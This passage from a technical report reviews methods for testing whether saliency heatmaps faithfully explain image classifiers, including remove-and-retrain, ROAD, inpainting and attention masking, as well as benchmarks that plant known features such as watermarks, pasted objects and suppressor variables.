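A different remedy is to make the edited images familiar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the edited training images.
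4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images, where a larger fall means a better heatmap.

An experiment with random pixels shows why the researchers thought retraining was necessary. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of normal ImageNet images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained on images edited in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information about the class was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

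Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101. With retraining, pixel gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order and no better than an edge detector, although they had appeared to work without it. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, also did worse than the random order. Two variants, one that squares the maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

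Retraining takes a lot of computation. The experiments required training five networks on each of 540 modified datasets. A more basic problem is that the accuracy is measured on newly trained networks, not the original one that the heatmaps describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

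It is less safe to infer that a map is unfaithful because accuracy stays high after retraining. In the invented hospital, a faithful map highlights only the printed letter. ROAR would remove the letter from every X-ray, and the new network would learn to detect the tumour instead. Its accuracy would stay high, so the faithful map would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant evidence can prevent a drop in accuracy, and they remove several different fractions of the pixels, hoping to reach the point where all of that evidence is gone. This helps only if the map ranks the evidence the original network didn't use next, and a faithful map need not do so.

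Hooker and colleagues' own artificial example has a similar problem. It has 16 features, of which only four contain information about the label, and all 16 share a source of noise. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, to represent the worst possible ranking. The original model quickly lost accuracy, but retrained models lost none until they started removing the informative features. They take this as a success for ROAR.

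But a model can depend on a feature that contains no information about the label by itself. If one feature is signal plus noise and another is the same noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. A least-squares model like the one in the example can use the 12 features this way. The original model's loss of accuracy would then be evidence that it used them. Retraining would hide that evidence, because a new model can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features. ROAR measures which features are needed to predict the label, and the original model may have used others.

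### Information in the shape of the holes

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good heatmap highlights the object. ROAR then replaces the object with a flat colour, but the position of the hole still shows which side it was on. A retrained network can reach full accuracy, so the good heatmap fails the test. The same could happen with the printed letter, because a grey patch in the corner identifies the clinic just as well as the letter did.

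Rong and colleagues describe this with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If *C* is the class, *M* is the mask that marks the removed pixels and *x*′ is the edited image, then

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*x*′; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x*′).

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class to someone who already knows the mask. The second term is what the mask alone reveals about the class, and the third is what the mask would add for someone who can already see the edited image. If the holes have an unmistakable colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is 0 and nothing offsets the second. In the left-and-right example, the mask alone is enough to identify the class, even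 though the remaining pixels reveal nothing about it.

The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks from heatmaps of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes harder to see. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, counting the four direct neighbours twice as much as the diagonal ones:

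*x* = ⅙ × (sum of direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of diagonal neighbours).

If some of the neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, removing the highest-scoring pixels first and removing the lowest-scoring first gave unrelated rankings of eight heatmap methods. The rank correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. Filling from neighbouring pixels raised these values to 0.61 and 0.58. Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage had caused much of the disagreement, which is plausible for the retrained networks. But a network that was never trained on images with holes can't have learned to associate the shapes of the holes with classes, so the improvement without retraining probably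 has another cause, such as the filled images looking more natural.

The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The preprint *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD alongside ordinary deletion and insertion to guard against leakage.

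### An advantage for blurry maps

ROAD hides the removed regions, but their shape still affects accuracy in another way. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random controls on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image removed, networks retrained under ROAR classified 71.0% of images correctly for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Neither control uses the network to choose which pixels to remove, so the difference comes from the shape of the removed region.

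Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the pixels around a small hole still show roughly what was there, whereas a rectangle can cover a whole bird. Blurring a heatmap joins its scattered bright points into larger patches, which should improve its score without adding any information about the network. Song and colleagues tested this on three image collections, with nine kinds of map and three removal levels. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Grad-CAM's maps, which are already coarse, gave mixed results.

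This casts some doubt on the two variants of SmoothGrad that did well in Hooker and colleagues' experiments. The researchers noticed that these variants seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the shape of the removed regions. Scattered random pixels are too weak a control for a map with large patches, and a random map with patches of a similar size would be fairer.

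Song and colleagues also give a small example in which an uninformative map scores better under ROAR than an informative one. An image has two pixels, and the label always equals the first. The model relies on the first pixel in half the cases and the second in the other half. The informative map highlights whichever pixel the model relies on, while the uninformative map always highlights the first, regardless of which one the model relies on. The uninformative map scores better because removing the first pixel always destroys the information about the label. They recommend reporting how blurry each map is alongside its score, but don't advise abandoning ROAR or ROAD.

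### Filling the hole with a plausible picture

A generative model can replace the removed pixels with realistic content based on the rest of the image, which is called inpainting. *IBO* (2024), a preprint on microscope images of tissue, inpaints with a diffusion model to avoid the out-of-distribution images that simpler replacements produce.

Inpainting works best when the surroundings don't predict the removed evidence. In the invented hospital, a generative model would probably fill the corner with plain background, and the tumour score would fall because the letter had gone. Inpainting works badly when the evidence is part of the background, as in Picard and colleagues' example of a classifier that identifies huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, but when the test removes it, the generative model uses the remaining snow around the hole to fill it with snow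 again. The score barely changes, so the test rates the faithful map poorly. If the test removes the dog instead, the generative model may fill that hole with snow too, adding to the evidence for a husky.

The result also depends on what the generative model can reconstruct. Picard and colleagues show two masks, one scattered at random and one more structured, that led to very similar reconstructions. Heatmaps that produced these masks would get similar deletion scores although they highlight different pixels. A developer can check for some of these effects by inpainting regions of the same shape elsewhere in the image, as *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* does with breast tissue. This shows how much inpainting alone changes the score, but it can't detect whether the generative model has painted the evidence back in.

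### Combining both removal orders

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) shows how much the replacement and the order of removal can change a ranking of heatmap methods. It compares Integrated Gradients (IG), layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and pixel gradients. The table ranks them from best to worst.

| Replacement | Highest-ranked regions removed first | Lowest-ranked regions removed first |
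|---|---|---|
| Pixels from a random training image | IG, LRP, gradients | LRP, gradients, IG |
| Diffusion inpainting | LRP, gradients, IG | IG, LRP, gradients |

Integrated Gradients comes first in two of the four tests and last in the other two. Changing only the replacement or only the order moves it from first to last, or from last to first.

To compare replacements, Blücher and colleagues remove regions in a random order and record the average probability of the original class. This is the random-order deletion score from the previous section, used here to judge the replacement instead of a map. A high score means that the classifier still recognises the class in partly replaced images, which they take as a sign that its outputs are reliable. The choice of replacement affected this score more than the network or the number or shape of the regions did. However, a replacement that leaves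 the evidence for the class in place would also get a high score.

A network's training also affects how it responds to replacement pixels. A standard ResNet50 did badly when the researchers filled regions with the average colour. Another ResNet50, trained with heavily altered images, confidently recognised the correct class even when most of the picture was missing. So a flat patch that looks unnatural to a person may disrupt one network but not another of the same design.

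Their remedy for the conflicting rankings is the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which subtracts one area under the curve from the other:

SRG = area with the lowest-ranked regions removed first − area with the highest-ranked removed first.

If both tests use the same replacement, this score equals the insertion score minus the deletion score. In the four-patch example from the previous section, the order C, A, B, D scores 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 and the order A, C, B, D scores 0.64 − 0.46 = 0.18. A random order has an expected score of 0 with any replacement, because the two areas are equal on average, and this makes results from different replacements easier to compare.

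Blücher and colleagues report consistent SRG rankings across 40 combinations of replacement and other settings. Picard and colleagues did not find the same consistency when they tried 12 heatmap methods with 10 replacements on a ResNet50. They suggest that the earlier study lacked replacements that remove a lot of information.

SRG can't remove the dependence in general, as the linear model shows. With zeros, ranking feature 1 first gives an SRG of 1 and ranking feature 2 first gives −1. With the training averages, the same rankings give −0.67 and 0.67, so the better-scoring ranking again depends on the replacement. SRG corrects for how much a replacement disturbs the classifier overall, but two replacements can still give different results because they compare the input with different reference values. SRG also combines the evidence about necessary and sufficient regions into one number,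 so a developer should still look at both curves.

### Blocking attention in a transformer

A test can remove a patch from a vision transformer's input without replacing its pixels. Attention masking sets the attention weights for the removed patch to 0 in every layer, so its content can't reach the rest of the network.

Attention masking doesn't work for convolutional networks, and it can only remove whole patches. A transformer trained only on complete images may still respond oddly when many patches are missing. Attention masking could also favour heatmaps made from attention weights, much as blackening may favour RISE.

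The September 2026 preprint *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares attention masking with three simpler replacements on breast MRI scans: black, white and the darkest value in each scan. The researchers trained a transformer on 792 scans to classify them as no lesion, benign or malignant, and tested it on 116. After standardising the brightness values, they set black to −10 and white to 10, both outside the range in the test scans. The table shows deletion scores averaged over the three classes, where lower is better. Two of the methods in it, Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, combine attention weights with gradients.

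| Map | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every map scored between 0.346 and 0.358, close to the random order's 0.355. A developer who tested only with black might have concluded that none of the maps were any good. With attention masking, the two best of these same maps scored 0.336, while the random order scored 0.512. Black patches lowered the model's confidence so quickly, even in a random order, that a good ranking could do little better.

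The preprint attributes these near-random results to fixed-intensity replacement in general, but reports them only for black. With white, Grad-CAM scored 0.332 and the random order 0.409, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. Using the darkest value in each scan, which is also a flat colour, separated all the maps from the random order. It did this almost as well as attention masking and would also work for a convolutional network. The problem here was probably the extreme value chosen for black, since white was equally far outside the normal range but did less damage.

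The preprint also concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about random order. Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead of Grad-CAM when the replacement was black and behind it when the replacement was white or the darkest value. The two were level when attention masking was used. The gap between them was never more than 0.01, and their intervals always overlapped. HiResCAM was always behind both. Its mathematical guarantee doesn't apply here because the network has more transformer layers after the features of each slice.

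Some small differences may also be errors. GMAR, another method that combines attention with gradients, scores 0.412 with attention masking in the comparison of replacements, but about 0.446 in the main results for the same test.

A test based on one class's score also favours Grad-CAM over attention rollout, which isn't specific to a class. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. With attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475 and Gradient Attention Rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. Ordinary attention rollout scored 0.413. Much of the apparent advantage of the gradient-based methods may therefore have come from explaining the class being scored. Averaging may also have damaged their maps in other ways, and the researchers don't claim that it is the best way to compare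 the methods.

The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the tests, because a heatmap can be faithful to a poor model. But a weak classifier may rely on faint or scattered cues, and its confidence may respond differently when parts of the image are removed. The researchers tested one network on one task, and they say it is unclear whether the same methods would rank first with a more accurate model.

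## Testing on images whose decisive feature is known

In deletion and insertion tests, researchers infer which regions a classifier used from its response to damaged images. They can also add a feature to the test images themselves, such as a printed mark or a pasted dog, and check whether the heatmap highlights it. They know exactly which pixels belong to the feature, so they don't need a radiologist's outline.

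Many of these benchmarks use roughly the same score, the share of the map that falls on the planted region *R*:

share = Σ |*m*ᵢ| over the pixels in *R* / Σ |*m*ᵢ| over all pixels,

where *m*ᵢ is the map's value at pixel *i*. A map confined to the region scores 1, and an even map scores whatever fraction of the image the region covers. A share of 0.3 is therefore good for a mark that covers 2% of the image but no better than chance for one that covers 30%.

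### Checking that the classifier uses the feature

Researchers who plant a feature in an image know where it is, but they can't assume that the classifier uses it. Suppose they print a letter on every X-ray that shows a tumour, and on no others, then train a classifier to detect tumours. The letter and the tumour both predict the label perfectly, so the network could learn to use either or both. If it uses only the tumour, a faithful heatmap won't highlight the letter, and will score 0 on a test that checks whether it does.

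*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) identifies this problem in an earlier benchmark, which showed dogs and birds on backgrounds that predicted the label perfectly. The benchmark's creators found that a classifier was accurate on the backgrounds alone and concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. When Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on the same data, it was highly accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together, so either one was sufficient.

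Other benchmarks rely on their designers' judgment. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, drew nine types of artificial cell and marked what distinguishes each type, such as a coloured border or a bar across the middle. They acknowledge that there may be no single right way to mark these features. The tenth class has no cell, so there is nothing to mark, but a network must still base its answer "no cell" on something.

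To establish which feature a network uses, researchers can remove a feature and record how the score changes, make every other feature useless for predicting the label, or build the network so that only certain pixels can affect the output. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a network and images that were both programmed by hand, so the features the network uses are known. In its tests, an unsuitable baseline or an unsuitable division of the image into segments made maps much less faithful. However, a hand-written network may not behave like a trained one.

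### Grids of photographs

*Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (Böhle et al., 2021) introduced a test that uses ordinary photographs. A researcher joins photographs of different classes into a grid, typically two by two, and makes a heatmap for one of the classes. The map should be brightest in the quadrant showing that class. In a two-by-two grid, an even map has 25% of its total brightness in each quadrant.

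But the network processes the whole grid, so any quadrant can influence the score. One grid in *Greedy PIG* (2023), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, contains three dogs (a schipperke, an otterhound and a Cardigan corgi) and a sea snake. If the schipperke's fur raises the otterhound score, a faithful map of that score highlights the schipperke too, and the test counts this as an error.

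*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) removes this ambiguity with a test called DiFull. DiFull passes each photograph through the network's spatial layers separately and gives each one its own final classification layers. The otterhound score then depends only on the otterhound photograph, so any brightness elsewhere must be wrong. The same reasoning applies to the network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built with a blind area. A variant called DiPart is closer to how a network normally runs but controls only part of the flow of information, as *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) also explains.

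DiFull shows which photographs can't contain the evidence, but not which part of the right photograph the network used. A heatmap that covered the otterhound's quadrant evenly would get a perfect share whether the network used the dog's head or the grass behind it.

### Pasted objects and questions about a scene

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects from one collection of photographs onto scenes from another. Their benchmark, BAM, has ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. They excluded scenes that already contained any of the ten objects, so any dog in a bamboo forest was pasted there.

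Every image has an object label and a scene label, and a classifier can be trained on either. The dog should therefore be brighter in the object classifier's map than in the scene classifier's. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains that the benchmark's scores compare two models on the same image or two images from the same dataset. These comparisons don't require knowing exactly how bright the dog should be.

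Yang and Kim also vary how informative the dog is. They define its commonality as the fraction of scene classes whose images all contain it. If every bamboo forest has a dog and no other scene does, the commonality is 0.1 and a dog is enough to identify the forest. If every bedroom and corn field has one too, the commonality is 0.3 and a dog only narrows the answer to three scenes. If every image of every scene has one, the commonality is 1 and the dog gives no information about the scene.

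Zhou, Booth and colleagues object that a scene classifier never has to use the dog, because the scene itself predicts the label. A faithful map could therefore leave out even a dog that appears in only one scene class. This is easy to check because the benchmark includes the original scene without the dog. If pasting the dog in doesn't change the classifier's score, the map shouldn't highlight the dog.

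*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used networks that answer questions about computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains three to ten objects that vary in size, colour, material and shape, according to *The Illusion of Competence* (2024). The question determines which objects are relevant, so the correct region can differ between questions about the same picture. If the question is about the colour of a small metal sphere, a map that highlights every object is wrong.

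Arras and colleagues compared ten heatmap methods, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier comparisons. Their score, relevance mass accuracy, is essentially the share defined above. However, they took the correct region from the question and did not test which region the network used. The two regions probably match for a simple question about one sphere, but they could differ for a question that compares several objects, because the network could find the answer in an unexpected way.

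### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) determines which parts of a bird a heatmap should highlight by removing parts from the image. The benchmark has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Software draws the birds, so it can redraw one without its beak and show the background that the beak had covered.

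Two design choices make the removal cleaner than in a photograph. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns the bird into another species. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not out of distribution. A part's importance is the drop in the score when it is removed, which is the subtraction from the first section.

The subtraction has the same weakness here as with the two printed letters. If the network can recognise a species from either its wings or its tail, neither part counts as important. Clean removal avoids unnatural images, but detecting redundant evidence still requires removing parts together.

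Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned these birds into white silhouettes on a black background. Some species looked identical without colour, so the team removed three. They trained the final layers of a ResNet50 to recognise the remaining 47, and it reached an F1 score of 0.89 (the score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They then compared the heatmaps from six methods with the importance of the parts.

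LIME removes random segments of the image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. KernelSHAP does the same but weights the samples to estimate Shapley values, which average over orderings, as the Shapley–Shubik method does. DeepLIFT passes the difference between the image's score and a baseline's score back through the network.

| Method | Similarity (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
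|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Pixel gradients | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

Similarity measures how much two maps overlap when each is treated as a distribution of importance, and 1 is a perfect match. AUC measures how well a map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, and 0.5 is chance. LIME has the worst similarity and the best AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background. The two methods' maps therefore leave the background dark and score well on AUC, but they don't distribute importance correctly among the bird's parts.

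The choice of replacement value probably doesn't explain the low similarity scores. Removing a part from a silhouette means setting that part's pixels to 0, and LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients also used 0 as the baseline or replacement. But other settings may have lowered some methods' scores. KernelSHAP used only 25 samples, and RISE used 600 masks that each showed about a tenth of the image.

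The benchmark also gives every pixel in a part the full importance of that part, which favours large parts. Suppose removing a 1,000-pixel wing lowers the score as much as removing a 20-pixel eye. In the benchmark's correct map, the wing then has 50 times the total importance of the eye. A map that split the total equally between them would have a similarity of only 0.52 to the correct map, although it correctly showed that both parts mattered equally.

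The scores also vary widely between images. Integrated Gradients has a mean similarity of 0.380 and a standard deviation of 0.430, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean. Many images must therefore have scored close to 0 and many others close to 1.

### Forcing a classifier to use a shortcut

Zhou, Booth and colleagues wanted a classifier that had to use a planted shortcut. They started with photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability *r* and otherwise switched it. They then edited the photographs according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. With *r* = 0.5, the new labels are independent of the species, so a classifier that doesn't use the watermark is right only half the time on average.

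High accuracy is therefore evidence that the network uses the edit. The probability of getting at least 190 of 200 test images right by guessing is about 10⁻⁴⁴. For other values of *r*, the highest expected accuracy without using the edit is the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*.

The correct region has to include places where an edit is missing. Suppose positive images have a watermark in the top strip and negative images have it in the bottom strip. A network can classify an image as negative because the top strip has no watermark, and a faithful map may then highlight that strip. Zhou, Booth and colleagues therefore count both strips as correct for every image. They point out that BAM and the dog-and-bird benchmark often count only the region edited for the target class, so they can score faithful maps as wrong.

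They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar species, with five kinds of edit: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise and a watermark. About 70 of the networks correctly classified more than 95% of the test images. For these networks, nearly all of the heatmap should fall on the edited region, whatever its size.

None of the five heatmap methods achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored about 40%. The maps also tended to locate a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the evidence, so they could mislead a viewer about why a prediction was negative.

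The researchers then varied the setup in several ways:

- They followed each network through training. As its accuracy rose, it had to rely more on the edit, but only SHAP with a watermark showed a clear and consistent rise in the share.
- They made the edits harder to see. No method reliably found the faint ones, which are the ones a developer most needs help with.
- They raised *r* so that the birds became informative again. For a perfect classifier, the Shapley value of the edit is then at least 1.5 − *r* of the total. With *r* = 0.8, for example, at least 70% of the map should fall on the edit. SHAP followed the expected decline for watermarks, but not for the other edits.

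For some of these edits, even a faithful map may not have a share close to 1. A network may detect that part of a photograph has been brightened by comparing it with the rest of the photograph. The surrounding pixels would then influence the output, although they reveal nothing about the label by themselves. A faithful map would highlight them, which would lower its share. The watermark results are more reliable because a network can recognise a watermark without using the rest of the image.

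### Shortcuts the user does not know about

The researchers in these experiments knew which feature they had planted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help a user who doesn't know what the shortcut is. They added artifacts to training images, verified that the resulting models relied on them, and tested heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation. All three kinds were ineffective when the user didn't know about the shortcut, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, as with a blurred background.

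A basic limit of heatmaps is that they show only where the evidence is. When the decisive feature is background blur, a map can be bright across the background and completely faithful, but the viewer still has to work out whether the network used the blur, the colour or the trees. A printed letter is easier to recognise as the evidence because its location nearly identifies it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also found heatmaps that falsely suggested a model depended on a shortcut. So a highlighted artifact is a reason to edit the image and test the model on the result, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on their X-rays.

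*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues for a more optimistic conclusion, that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares the explanations of models that use a shortcut with those of models that don't. A measurable difference between the two sets shows that the explanations contain some information about the shortcut. But a developer usually has no shortcut-free model for comparison, so the shortcut is harder to notice in practice than this test suggests.

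### When useless pixels help the classifier

The surrounding pixels in the brightness example would be suppressor variables. Statisticians use this term for features that help a classifier although they reveal nothing about the label by themselves, like the 12 uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial example. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a simple example:

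*x*₁ = *s* + *d*, *x*₂ = *d*.

Here *s* is the signal and *d* is unrelated noise, so the best classifier computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*.

Suppose *s* is 1 for positive images and −1 for negative ones, and the noise is 5 in two images. The noise averages 0 over all images, so 0 is a natural replacement for *x*₂.

| Image | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output | Output with *x*₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
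| Negative | 4 | 5 | −1 | 4 |

Without *x*₂, the classifier labels both images positive. So *x*₂ is necessary for classifying the negative image correctly, and a map that gave it 0 would be unfaithful, even though *x*₂ alone does not predict the label.

Photographs can contain suppressors too. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, suggest that a network might use the background to judge the lighting and correct the brightness of the object. In a medical example from Gjølbye and colleagues, a model predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses an unaffected region to measure the noise. A heatmap may highlight both regions, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that both are involved in the disease.

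Clark and colleagues count such highlights as errors. In their benchmark, a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the label or the researchers have built in such an association. By this ground truth, which is about the labels rather than the model, *x*₂ is unimportant.

The benchmark's images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain shapes made of four blocks, like Tetris pieces. Some tasks require a classifier to tell a T from an L. Others move and rotate the shapes, or make the label depend on whether the two shapes have the same sign. The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels alike, so a classifier can estimate the noise under a shape from the pixels around it and subtract it.

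Clark and colleagues tested sixteen heatmap methods on three types of network, using only images that the networks classified correctly. One of their two scores is again the share of the map that falls on the correct pixels. The other is based on earth mover's distance, which measures how far the map's values would have to move to cover the shape evenly.

Most maps scored worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. With smoothed noise, an edge filter that didn't use the network beat nearly all the methods, both when the shapes moved and rotated and when the label depended on their signs. No method was best overall. Networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps of the same images.

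The fall in the scores is hard to interpret as a loss of faithfulness. In the simplest task, the linear classifier was right on 89.7% of test images with independent noise. With smoothed noise, it was right on all of them, even though the researchers had made the shapes fainter relative to the background. This would happen if the classifier were using the background to cancel the noise. A faithful map should then highlight the background, and so score lower. Replacing the background pixels and recording the change in the output would show how much of the fall this use of the background explains.

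Independent noise gives a clearer test because the pixels around a shape carry no information about the label or the noise under the shape. Using those pixels would not help a well-trained classifier, so a map that highlights them is probably wrong by both definitions, unless the network learned accidental patterns in its training images.

### Which definition to use

Clark and colleagues argue that people often expect a heatmap to show features that are related to the label. For example, a highlighted suppressor would mislead a researcher who uses a classifier to look for signs of a disease. Clark and colleagues also doubt that tests of faithfulness can replace this kind of check, because such tests can themselves assign high importance to suppressors. They add that an association with the label can be measured objectively.

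A developer deciding whether to release the classifier needs to know about *x*₂. If *x*₂ comes from a sensor that fails, or from a background that looks different at another hospital, the predictions will change. A map that leaves out *x*₂ because *x*₂ has no association with disease would hide this risk.

Both goals are reasonable, but they require different maps. Only the developer is asking about faithfulness, so a low score on XAI-TRIS doesn't by itself show that a map is unfaithful.

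Gjølbye and colleagues proposed a method in May 2025, called PatternLocal, that removes suppressors from heatmaps. It starts with a simple linear model that imitates the network near one image, such as the one LIME fits. It then takes training images that resemble this one and measures how closely each feature varies with the linear model's output *ŷ*:

*a*ᵢ = Cov(*x*ᵢ, *ŷ*) / (Var(*ŷ*) + λ),

where Cov is the covariance, Var is the variance and λ is a constant that keeps the result stable. In the example, *ŷ* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*. With λ = 0, *x*₁ gets 1, because it rises and falls with *s*. *x*₂ gets 0, because the noise is unrelated to *s*.

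The researchers say that the method remains faithful to the model because it uses the model's imitated output instead of the true label. This makes the map depend on the model, but that isn't enough to make it faithful by this report's definition. Setting *x*₂ to 0 reverses the prediction for the negative image, and the map doesn't show this.

The formula can also highlight features that the network doesn't use. In the invented hospital, the letter and the tumour always appear together in the training images. If the tumours were always in the same place, the tumour would vary with the output just as closely as the letter does, and PatternLocal would give both the same importance. A developer looking for shortcuts would see the tumour highlighted even though it has no effect on the score.

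The results are mixed even by the benchmark's own definition. On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the label depended on the signs of the shapes. It also beat them when the shapes moved, except that with smoothed noise it did no better than simple edge filters. When smoothed noise replaced independent noise, the other methods got worse and PatternLocal stayed stable.

They also tested it on brain MRI slices with artificial lesions. The table shows the earth mover's distance and the share of the map outside the lesions, where lower is better for both. The last two columns use only map values above 0.9.

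| Method | Distance | Share outside | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Edge filter (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

PatternLocal beat only LIME on the full maps, but had the shortest distance of the nine methods tested once the cut-off was applied. Even then, 83% of what remained was outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose figure varied a lot from image to image. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that the cut-off is more realistic because people look mainly at the brightest regions. They tuned PatternLocal's settings against the known lesions on separate images, while several competing methods had no settings to tune.

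### From simple images to photographs and scans

Planted features are usually compact, and one or two of them decide the label, whereas the evidence in a chest X-ray can be faint, spread out and redundant. A method that finds a watermark may therefore fail on a scan, and a method that does badly on small shapes may do better on large ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe their synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation on real applications.

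Small details of the images can change the result. Edge filters did well on some XAI-TRIS tasks partly because the shapes had sharp outlines, but they put almost none of their brightest values on the lesions in the MRI slices, which have soft edges. When the XAI-TRIS shapes moved and rotated, Clark and colleagues had to make them stand out strongly before the networks could learn the task, and they warn that objects in real images are usually much less distinct.

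A heatmap method's score on one network is also a poor guide to its score on another. On the same XAI-TRIS images with photographs as backgrounds, maps from the convolutional network did well, while those from a simpler, fully connected network tended to highlight the background.

A failure on a simple task is usually more informative than a success. If the printed letter is the only feature that predicts the label, and a method's heatmap for an accurate classifier misses it, a developer has little reason to trust that method to find a subtle cue. A method that finds the letter could still miss a subtle cue, because the letter is easy to find.

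Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a dry run before analysing the real model. A hospital could add a mark to its own X-rays, randomise the labels, and train a network of the intended design that has to use the mark. It could then check whether the planned heatmap method finds the mark, and repeat the test with smaller and fainter marks to learn when the method starts to miss them. The images and the type of network stay close to those in real use. However, the network in the dry run learns only to find a mark, while the real one may combine dozens of weaker cues, so a method that describes the first faithfully could still misrepresent the second.

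## Comparing maps with annotated objects and lesions

Few developers plant features in their images, but many have images in which someone has already boxed an object or outlined a lesion. A localisation score measures how well a heatmap matches these annotations. The score depends on the heatmap, the classifier and a few settings unrelated to either.

### Points, overlaps and thresholds

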